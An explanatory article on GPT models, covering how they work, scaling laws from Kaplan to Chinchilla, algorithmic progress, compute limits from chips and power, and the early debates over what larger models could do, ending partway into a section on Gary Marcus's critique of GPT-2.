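# The growth of GPT models' capabilities and forecasts of how fast text-generating AI would change society

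## GPT models and the three kinds of forecast made about them

GPT models are programs made by the American company OpenAI that write text. Newer ones also write software and operate a computer for their users. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and a transformer is a type of neural network. OpenAI released the first GPT in June 2018 and the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. For most of that time, people have been forecasting what the next model would be able to do, how quickly the public would start using it, and how it would affect writing, jobs and public debate.

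### How the models work

A GPT model is a language model, a program that has learned to predict the next piece of a text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives the example "George bought some baseball equipment, a ball, a glove, and a". The model computes a probability for every possible continuation of those words. "Bat" should get a high probability, "racket" a lower one and "Tuesday" almost none. The model writes everything, from poems to software, by picking one of the likely continuations, adding it to the text and predicting again.

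GPT models process text in pieces called tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The method that produces tokens starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often, so a common word ends up as one token and a rare word as several. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues used 40,000 merges for the first GPT, which they described in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*.

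The model's parameters are adjustable numbers that determine the probabilities. During training, the program predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text, compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. The loss measures the error. For a single token it is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the correct token, so the loss is 0.11 if p was 90%, 0.69 if p was 50%, and 4.6 if p was 1%. The model's loss is the average over a long text, and lower is better. Researchers often convert it into "perplexity", which is e raised to the power of the loss. On a standard collection of English text, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8. GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5, which corresponds to a blind guess among about 20 equally likely words.

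Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that all this takes. Brown and colleagues count it as follows. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, so the total is six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. A machine doing a million billion operations a second would need ten years to train it.

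Everything so far describes pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage for the early models. Post-training then teaches the model to answer a user's question instead of just continuing the text. For GPT-4, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's answers, and further training adjusts the parameters towards the kind of answer they prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after this step on multiple-choice exams and finds the same average score, so at that point the knowledge came from pre-training. Later post-training had wider aims, such as long reasoning and work in many steps. OpenAI writes that it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks in fewer tokens and with fewer retries. A forecast based only on pre-training compute leaves out whatever these later stages add.

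Few-shot prompting is another way to adapt a model to a task. It involves no further training, so the model's parameters don't change. The first GPT needed a separate round of training on labelled examples for each new task. Brown and colleagues instead put solved examples into GPT-3's input, typically 10 to 100 of them, and asked it to complete the next one. The baseball sentence comes from such a prompt, where it followed a solved sentence about Alice visiting her friend, with "Bob" as the missing word. Several such examples make it clear that the answer should be exactly one word. On the full test, which asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. It did worse with one example than with none, perhaps because one is too few to establish the pattern.

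That test is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing models. Benchmark scores are less solid than they look because they depend so much on how the questions are asked. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% with no examples, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with as many as fit in its input, so a forecast of a WebQuestions score would mean little without the number of examples. Test questions can also turn up in the training text. A bug in OpenAI's filter left some in GPT-3's, and retraining would have cost too much, so Brown and colleagues rescored the model on only the clean questions. This changed little on most benchmarks, but they dropped several that overlapped almost completely with the training text. OpenAI later found parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, in GPT-4's training data and left BIG-bench out of the results.

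### From GPT-1 to GPT-6.2 Astra

The table lists OpenAI's main models and leaves out most smaller and intermediate versions. It includes o1, which has no GPT in its name but belongs to the same line.

| Model | Date | Published parameters | Published training data | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | about 0.1 billion | over 7,000 books | Pre-training on plain text, then a short training for each task |
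| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB of web text, roughly 10 billion tokens | Some translation, summarising and question answering with no training for those tasks |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | Few-shot prompting |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022, in ChatGPT | none | none | Post-training for conversation |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | none | none | Images as well as text in the input |
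| o1 | September 2024 | none | none | Long written reasoning before the answer |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | none | none | Quick answers and long reasoning in one system |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | none | none | New records in operating a computer, browsing and software engineering |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | none | none | Better professional work with fewer output tokens, at a lower price |

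Some figures for training data measure how much text was collected, and others measure how much the model processed in training. The 10 billion tokens for GPT-2 are an estimate of the text collected, which Dale (2020) derives from the 40 gigabytes in *GPT-3*, an early review of that model's commercial prospects. Radford and colleagues ran the first GPT through its books 100 times, so it processed far more tokens than the collection contained. GPT-3 processed fewer tokens than its collection contained. Dale gives 499 billion, which is the size of the whole collection, but the model trained on 300 billion. It went through the Wikipedia portion more than three times and through less than half of the largest portion, a filtered crawl of the web. The compute formula needs the number of tokens processed, so using the size of the collection instead would overstate GPT-3's compute by two thirds.

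GPT-3 is the last model in the table with a published size. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, its training compute or details of its data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". By contrast, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it gave the number of parameters but withheld the full model for fear of misuse. Dale records that OpenAI released the full model nine months later.

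Outsiders could only guess at GPT-4's size. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) tries to infer it from a graph in OpenAI's report. If the model followed the 2020 scaling formula, it would have had around 17 trillion parameters. If only part of the network worked on each token, a design that needs less training text, the estimate falls to about 1.1 trillion. The fifteenfold difference comes entirely from the choice of assumption. Any compute figure for GPT-4 or its successors also rests on outside estimates, some much more careful than this one.

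The same is true of other developers. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases with publicly downloadable parameters against 24 criteria. Among the releases they could compare with a predecessor, disclosure fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. Only two of the 41 reported the compute of the final training run fully enough to meet the criterion.

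The missing model sizes can't be inferred from version numbers. GPT-2 had more than ten times the parameters of GPT-1, and GPT-3 more than a hundred times those of GPT-2, so at first a new number did mean a large increase in size. But GPT-6.2 arrived eleven weeks after GPT-6, and Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, lists two other releases in between, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Much of the change since September has been in cost. According to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. These changes may greatly affect how many people use the model, but they are very weak evidence of its size.

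### Ability, use and effect

The GPT-2 announcement contains three kinds of forecast. OpenAI expected performance to rise with more compute and data, which is a forecast of capability. It expected systems like GPT-2 to turn into writing assistants and better dialogue agents, which is a forecast of use. It also expected that fake content would become cheaper to produce and that the public would have to become more sceptical of text online, which is a forecast of effect.

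A model that can do something may not be used for it, and its use may not bring the expected change, but forecasts of capability, use and social effect are easy to confuse. Suppose a forecaster predicted in 2020 that within three years a model would turn a score sheet into a match report that editors could not tell from a reporter's, that half of all local newspapers would print such reports every week, and that their sports desks would shrink by a quarter. If a model can write such reports within two years, but only one paper in ten uses it because editors worry about invented goals, the forecaster was right about capability and wrong about use. The sports desks might still shrink by a quarter because advertising collapsed, in which case the third forecast would come true for a reason unrelated to language models.

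Each kind of forecast needs different evidence. Researchers can answer a question about capability in an afternoon by running a benchmark. Measuring use requires surveys or the companies' own records, and "uses it" can mean anything from once a year to all day. Effects are the hardest to establish because researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the models, which nobody can observe.

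Dale's review is a good early example of separating capability from use. Dale granted that GPT-3 often answered questions correctly, but a user who does not already know the answer cannot tell which answers are correct. Dale therefore advised against every use in which the truth of the output matters, and thought tools that draft emails or advertisements were much safer because a person accepts, rejects or edits each draft. On this argument, use depends on how easily somebody can check the output as well as on its average quality.

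### How to judge a forecast

None of the statements in the GPT-2 announcement has a date or a number, so it is hard to see what would have proved them wrong. A forecast that can fail needs a question with a definite answer, a resolution date, and an agreed source for the answer. "Artificial general intelligence by 2026" has only the date, so two forecasters who disagreed about it could look at the same model and both claim to be right. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that when the model came out, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether the model met the definition.

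A good forecast also states how unsure the forecaster is. For example, a forecaster might predict when a model will reach 90% on some benchmark by giving a median of mid-2028 and an 80% interval from early 2027 to 2033. The forecaster thinks the true date is equally likely to fall before or after the median. The median will almost never be exactly right, and missing by a year is not a failure if the interval allowed for it. A forecaster is well calibrated if their 80% intervals contain the true date about 80% of the time, which one can only check over many forecasts. The intervals must also be narrow enough to be useful, since one spanning centuries would nearly always contain the true date without helping anyone.

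The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Squaring the gap rewards honesty, because if a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Scores for AI forecasts call for particular caution, because ten forecasts about the same model tend to be right or wrong together and so provide much less evidence about a forecaster than ten unrelated ones.

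Some forecasters extrapolate a curve. For GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a formula to the loss of smaller models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss. It made this prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results. Before training ended, it also registered predictions for HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. These left out the 15 hardest problems because the method uses the logarithm of the success rate, and a small model that never solves a problem has a measured rate of zero, which has no logarithm. This kind of extrapolation has the least data for abilities that small models lack altogether, which are often the ones people most want to know about.

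Other forecasters pool judgements by asking many people and taking the middle answer. If five experts answer 2028, 2030, 2033, 2045 and 2100, the median is 2033, while the single answer of 2100 pulls the mean up to 2047. Pooling cancels errors in different directions, but not an error that all five experts share, for instance because they have read the same optimistic paper.

A scenario is a story with dates, in which each event leads to the next. Its strength is that the writer has to explain how a better model would lead to, say, fewer jobs, a step missing from both curves and surveys. But adding detail makes the whole story less likely. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance given the ones before, all ten come true about 11% of the time. It therefore makes little sense to mark an entire scenario right or wrong. Readers can check its events one by one, and they should ask its writers separately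 for their median dates, since the dates in the story may be earlier or later than the ones the writers think most likely.

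## How prediction error falls as training compute grows

### The power laws of 2020

OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss from much smaller models because loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured that curve and fitted three formulas to it. In these formulas, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and C is the training compute in FLOP.

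- With plenty of text: loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
- With a large enough model: loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
- With compute divided between the two in the best way: loss = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050

These are power laws, which means that multiplying the input by a given factor always changes the loss by the same proportion. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Using ten times the compute multiplies it by 0.89, so each further 11% cut takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

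Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web pages, then measured the loss on pages they had held back. Changing the network's shape at a fixed size, for example by using a few wide layers instead of many narrow ones, changed the loss by only a few percent. A forecaster could therefore ignore most design details and consider only the size of the model and the amount of text and compute used to train it.

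The experiments also showed that a large model learns more from each token than a small one. For a fixed amount of compute, it seemed best to train a very large model and stop long before it had finished improving. In the fitted formulas, the best number of parameters grows with compute C as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, so with ten times the compute, the best model would have about 5.4 times the parameters and train on 1.9 times the text. "Big models may be more important than big data," Kaplan and colleagues wrote. Developers followed this approach. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG had 530 billion, but both trained on roughly as many tokens as GPT-3.

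Kaplan and colleagues noticed that this plan could not go on forever, because two of their laws eventually contradict each other. If text grows only as about C^0.26, the loss can fall no faster than about C^−0.025 under the law for text. Under the law for compute, it falls twice as fast, as C^−0.050. At some point the loss predicted by the compute law drops below the minimum set by the text law, so one of the laws must fail. They estimated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, though each quantity could be off by a factor of ten either way. They conjectured that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in text. They also thought that point was many orders of magnitude away, but four months later GPT-3 came within a factor of six of the estimated parameter count.

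### The Chinchilla correction

A different division of compute removes most of the contradiction. If text grows with the square root of compute, then under the text law the loss can fall as C^−0.048, almost as fast as the compute law predicts. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found this division by experiment in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, most with more than 500 million parameters, and estimated the best split in several ways. In one, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and looked for the size with the lowest loss. Their estimates of the exponent for parameters ranged from 0.46 to 0.50, compared with 0.73 from Kaplan and colleagues. Parameters and text should therefore each grow roughly threefold when compute grows tenfold.

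To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4·N^(−0.34) + 410.7·D^(−0.28)

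The 1.69 is the irreducible loss. Even a perfect predictor can't know for certain which word a writer will choose next, so no amount of training removes it. The other two terms are the reducible loss, one part due to the model being too small and the other to its having seen too little text. GPT-3 shows how they trade off:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Reducible loss |
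|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Smaller model, more text | 40 billion | 1.31 trillion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Four fifths of GPT-3's reducible loss came from too little text. By the same formula, a model of GPT-3's size would need about twice the text, and so twice the compute, to lower its loss by 0.04.

The exact coefficients are less reliable than the general rule. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the formula fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the published exponents were rounded too much. The reported confidence interval was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. With the coefficients from their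 refit, the two models in the table get 0.19 and 0.18. The smaller model still does better, but GPT-3 would need only about 40% more text to match it. The refit also gives a best ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, whereas the original formula implied about 70. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the exercise with a more exact reading of the graph and again found an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval more than forty times as wide as the one originally reported.

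Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap between the 2020 result and Chinchilla's to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into numbers the network can process. These are a negligible share of a large model but can be half of a very small one. When Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, left out the same parameters and looked only at small models, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 2020 figure. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, instead reproduced the original experiments and found three causes: the uncounted compute used by the network's last layer, a badly chosen warm-up period at the start of training, and training settings that did not suit every model size.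 In both accounts, errors that hardly mattered at the sizes tested became large when developers extrapolated to models a hundred times bigger.

### What the correction did to forecasts

The correction made some forecasts of advanced AI later and others earlier. Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines, as *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* summarises it, first estimated how many parameters a network would need to match a person at a task, then used scaling laws to work out how much training that would take. With the number of parameters fixed, the new rule requires more text and therefore more compute, which makes the forecast date later. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with a trillion parameters should train on 21.2 trillion tokens, using about 400 times GPT-3's compute. Forecasters who instead extrapolated performance had reason to expect progress sooner, because reaching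 a given loss now took less compute.

The Chinchilla estimates removed the basis for forecasts of ever larger parameter counts, such as the guess, derived from the 2020 formula, that GPT-4 would have 17 trillion parameters. By those estimates, even a 10-trillion-parameter model should be trained on 216 trillion tokens, which would take about 40,000 times GPT-3's compute.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that will run a model for millions of users also pays for every token the model writes. Smaller models cost less per token, so many developers now train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. A model's parameter count is therefore now a very poor guide to its quality without the number of training tokens.

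### The same loss for less compute

The laws above describe one way of training at one time. Better methods lower the whole curve, so a later model reaches the same loss with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. If it halves the compute needed, a developer with the same budget can train a model that would previously have required twice as much compute.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, used about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given loss. The paper adjusted the Chinchilla formula so that each parameter and token counts for more each year, at a constant rate fitted to the data. It estimated that the compute needed halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year. The 90% interval runs from 2 to 22 months, which corresponds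 to yearly reductions of 64-fold to 1.5-fold. Over 2014 to 2023, the central estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain from better methods, though nobody has directly observed a gain that large. Compute itself grew about a millionfold over the same period.

Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) identifies a weakness in this estimate: it treats all developers in a given year as equally good. If developers with better methods also choose to use different amounts of compute, the fit can't separate the effect of methods from the effect of compute. Ho concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

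Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments instead, removing improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10, and those they took from other research for less than another factor of 10, which leaves most of the factor of 22,000 unexplained. They then compared transformers with the LSTM, an older type of network, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they attribute 88% of the gain they can account for, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rebalancing.

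If that is right, much of what looks like a stream of inventions is the effect of a couple of inventions that help more as compute grows, and algorithmic progress would slow if compute growth did. But the models tested had at most 29 million parameters, and the result is extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, farther than the range over which the Kaplan exponents failed.

More recent estimates are even further apart, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds the text and model size fixed and gets about 1.6× per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly models trained with less compute match an earlier model's benchmark scores. Its estimate therefore also includes gains from better training text and from training small models on a larger model's output, which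 can save a great deal of compute. Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is 10× per year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

The uncertainty strongly affects forecasts of whether AI could speed up its own development. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated whether AI research done by AI would keep accelerating with no additional chips or people. It did in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

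### Text, money, chips and power

A loss curve shows how far prediction error falls with more compute, but not whether anyone can obtain that compute. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 forecast by Epoch AI, examined the limits set by power, chips, text and unavoidable delays within a training run. It estimated that the largest feasible run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than 600,000 times as much as GPT-3's. Training compute has so far grown fast enough to stay on course for that size. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest runs probably use over 10²⁶ FLOP.

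The earliest worry was that training text would run out. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* estimated that Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web pages, held a little over a trillion tokens, and expected other websites, books and private data to increase the supply at least tenfold. Chinchilla was trained on more than a trillion tokens in 2022, and training sets have since grown about 2.5 times per year. That is close to the Chinchilla rule, under which five times the compute requires √5, or about 2.2, times the text. Developers have also turned to filtered text and to text written by other models, but *Slowdown After 2028* still expects natural text to run out towards the end of the decade.

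Cost has not yet stopped the growth of training compute, but it is rising quickly. Training costs grow 3.5 times per year, and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance every year. Together, these roughly account for the fivefold annual growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that computing cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Those sums cover more than training runs, and they depend on investors and customers continuing to pay.

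Chips are the tightest limit in 2026. In May, the think tank CNAS called chip production a binding constraint in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), because new factories take years to build. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) found demand still ahead of supply in November, with one company in Taiwan doing almost all the production. In The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*, all three large memory makers report that most of their 2026 supply is sold out, and the rent for a chip launched in 2022 has risen by around 30%. An Epoch AI forecast of April 2025, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, had expected companies to get enough chips and capital but run short of electricity.

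The total computing power of newly sold AI chips now grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, their share of the world's new chips will double each year. That can't continue for long, particularly as the same chips must also serve a growing number of users.

Power is a slower constraint. The 2025 forecast was that the leading system in June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts. In late 2026 the largest data centres are still only approaching one gigawatt, enough to power about a million American homes. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that bigger sites would take longer and so slow the growth of compute, citing Meta's Hyperion, then due in late 2029 or 2030. As of November 2026, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to have more than twice the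 computing capacity of today's largest site by January 2028, so the delay looks shorter than feared, at least for this project.

### Why loss does not predict tasks

Even if none of these limits takes effect and a forecaster knows the next model's loss to three decimal places, the forecaster still won't know which tasks the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and training raises the model's probability for the right answer from 1% to 90%, the model has learned to add, but this lowers its average loss by only 0.000045. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide what look like changes in kind.

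Some abilities can get worse even when average prediction error falls. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher and scored higher in most MMLU subjects, but it scored lower in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

Forecasters need a second curve, fitted to the scores of earlier models, to convert loss into a benchmark score. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* fitted such curves to the eight sizes of GPT-3. Scores on most types of task improved fairly steadily as the loss fell. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words, however, didn't improve at all among the smaller models, then rose very quickly. Someone who had seen only the smaller models could have forecast GPT-3's loss well but would have had no reason to expect that it could add.

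## The dispute over what larger models would be able to do

People were guessing at GPT-3's abilities more than a year before it existed. On 21 March 2019, the month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, avturchin, a user of the web forum LessWrong, predicted that GPT-3 would appear in 2020 with between 100 billion and a trillion parameters. The user expected it to learn from 400 gigabytes of text and from pictures, translate, convert between text and pictures, and reach "70 per cent of human performance".

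The size of GPT-3 turned out to be much easier to predict than what it would be able to do. After its release, avturchin marked the predictions. The year and the number of parameters were right. The parameter prediction was a real success, since even the bottom of the range was 67 times the size of GPT-2. The amount of text was roughly right, at 570 gigabytes. The prediction about pictures was wrong, because GPT-3 handled only text, and so was a guess that the public would not hear of the model until 2021. The 70% got no mark, and it would have been hard to mark without knowing which tasks and which humans it referred to.

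### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, took the boldest view in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that simple artificial neurons and a simple learning method are enough to produce intelligence, provided that the network is very large and its training very varied. Abilities such as reasoning would then appear without anyone designing them. The main evidence was GPT-3. OpenAI had kept the basic design of GPT-2, made it 117 times larger and got a model that could pick up a task from a few examples. Gwern had expected the gains to be fading by about 100 billion parameters, but they were not.

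Gwern offers an explanation of why predicting the next word might lead to something like reasoning. In this account, a network first learns whatever takes the least capacity. If it sees only a few sums, memorising them takes less capacity than learning to add. But the web contains so many sums that memorising them all would take up far too much of the network, so at some point learning the rule for addition takes less capacity. The switch from memorising sums to using the rule could be quite sudden.

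In OpenAI's own tests, the ability to do arithmetic seemed to switch on as models grew. The tests covered ten kinds of arithmetic, with 2,000 random problems of each kind and some solved examples in the input. On two-digit addition, the models with up to 6.7 billion parameters scored below 20%. The 13-billion-parameter model got just over half right, and the full GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got them all right. GPT-3 also solved 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions, but only about a quarter of the four-digit problems and a tenth of the five-digit ones.

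The two-digit score is weaker evidence of real calculation than it seems. There are only 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, and Gwern estimated that a network could probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a rule for addition would take. The three-digit scores are better evidence, because there are a million pairs of numbers below 1,000. OpenAI found just 17 of its 2,000 three-digit additions in the training text, though it searched for only two ways of writing them. It also noticed that GPT-3's wrong answers often lacked a carried one, and took this as a sign of real calculation. Readers on LessWrong objected that a model that had only memorised single-digit sums would make the same mistake. But 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits produce a carry, so a model that never carried would get only about 30% of three-digit additions right, and GPT-3 scored higher than that.

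The scaling hypothesis was much vaguer about which abilities would come next. Gwern guessed from the graphs that models would solve WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. He had no way to predict when other abilities would appear, and asked, "How do we predict what emerges when?"

Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern (2022) made a longer list of predictions and has since graded many of them. One, based on the Chinchilla result, was that parameter counts would stop growing, which outsiders can't check for GPT models. Another, that neural networks would take over the analysis of tables of data, is marked "largely true". Gwern also predicted that the largest image models would stop being fooled by tiny, deliberate changes to a picture, but a 2025 note calls this "not yet proven" and says researchers dropped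 the subject. Models that keep learning while in use have good support in research, according to Gwern, but developers don't use the method. Gwern considers the prediction about companies' willingness to release their models the most important mistake. A tentative suggestion that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden advance looks very good in 2026, since Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes AI proving dozens of specialised theorems by the middle of the year.

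### Does better prediction make a model smarter?

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who had spent a lot of time with GPT-2, was far less impressed. His May 2020 post, *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, calls GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 solved examples per task. BERT-Large, a Google model about 500 times smaller, scored 69.0 after further training on the tasks, and the best specialised system scored 89.0. Because a model that small did almost as well, nostalgebraist saw no new kind of intelligence in GPT-3's score.

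In 2021 he set out the disagreement more carefully. Nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, reconstructs the enthusiasts' argument in four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and text, with no new ideas needed.
2. It may keep falling until only the real unpredictability of text is left.
3. A model that predicted text that well would have a large share of all human abilities. To predict the next line of an advanced mathematics textbook perfectly, for example, it would have to know the mathematics.
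4. Each affordable increase in scale makes the model noticeably smarter.

Nostalgebraist accepted all of this except the last step. Even if a perfect predictor would be as capable as a person, that doesn't establish whether a noticeably smarter model requires ten times more compute or 10¹⁰⁰ times more. The abilities people care about most might depend on a final reduction in loss that is too small to measure. Enthusiasts believed in the last step mainly because GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, so he asked how anyone knew that it was.

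His main complaint was about few-shot tests. A researcher testing whether a mouse can solve a maze puts food at the end, but a few-shot test gives a language model no comparable incentive to show what it can do. The model continues text in a plausible way, so if the text looks like the work of someone bad at sums, the plausible continuation is a wrong answer. A low score can therefore hide an ability. People also tend to overestimate how much better a larger model is at the task, because part of its higher score comes from being better at identifying which task the prompt is asking for.

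GPT-3's French-to-English translation score rose as the prompt included more examples, but it could not have learned French from 100 sentences. A blogger called janus, whose experiments nostalgebraist describes, found that when GPT-3 failed without examples, it often hadn't attempted a translation. It had repeated the French sentence or started a new line. GPT-3 could already translate, and the examples mostly made it clear that a translation was wanted. A clear enough instruction worked as well, and a single example was sometimes worse than none, because the model treated it as relevant to the next sentence. WiC, a SuperGLUE task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is a similar case. GPT-3 scored 49.4% on it, which is no better than guessing, but a commenter on the 2020 post reported that somebody had since closed half the gap just by rewriting the prompt.

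The way models are trained also gave Nostalgebraist a reason to expect gradual improvement. Raising the probability of the right token from 1% to 2% lowers the loss on that token by 0.69, as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore rewards a model for becoming slightly less bad at its worst subjects before it becomes excellent at anything. On this view, even a small model can do a little of everything, and a larger one does the same things more reliably. One of his GPT-3 samples begins as an accurate encyclopaedia article on a Harry Potter film. The headmaster, Dumbledore, then dies but later appears alive in hospital, and the text ends as a film review. He predicted that such lapses would happen "a little less often" with GPT-4.

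He concluded that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would probably automate all the routine language work that one could almost imagine giving to GPT-3, but they would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't. Their abstract reasoning would improve but remain a weak point, and "little will come of it".

He published this as an unfinished draft in November 2021, four months after writing it, and no longer fully endorsed all of it. He had written that no one knew how well GPT models would do if their abilities were properly elicited, but a March 2021 paper had already done this by training the prompt itself, and its GPT models matched BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE. He had also written that arithmetic was the only sudden jump he knew of, but he then learned of early BIG-bench results that showed jumps on two more tasks at around 100 billion parameters. In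 a later review of the 2020 post, however, he wrote that it "holds up well in hindsight".

His criticism of few-shot tests was right, and it applies to any score that depends on the wording of a prompt. His forecast about reasoning was wrong, because models can now prove new theorems, which GPT-2 could not do even unreliably. The same results count against *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a sceptical LessWrong post of January 2022. It argued that such models mainly fill in gaps between things they have seen and have trouble finding rules that hold beyond them, and noted that GPT-3 got only 35% on physics questions where guessing would give 25%. It is still unclear whether scale produced the reasoning, because the models of 2026 have had a lot of training that GPT-3 never had.

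### Everyday mistakes and a bet

The psychologist Gary Marcus thought GPT-2 had already settled the dispute. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, he gave the model the beginnings of simple stories to complete. In its completions, two trophies on a table plus another one made five, four plates with one cookie each held 24 cookies, and someone who grew up in Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. GPT-2 got about 20.6% right on a small benchmark Marcus had made.

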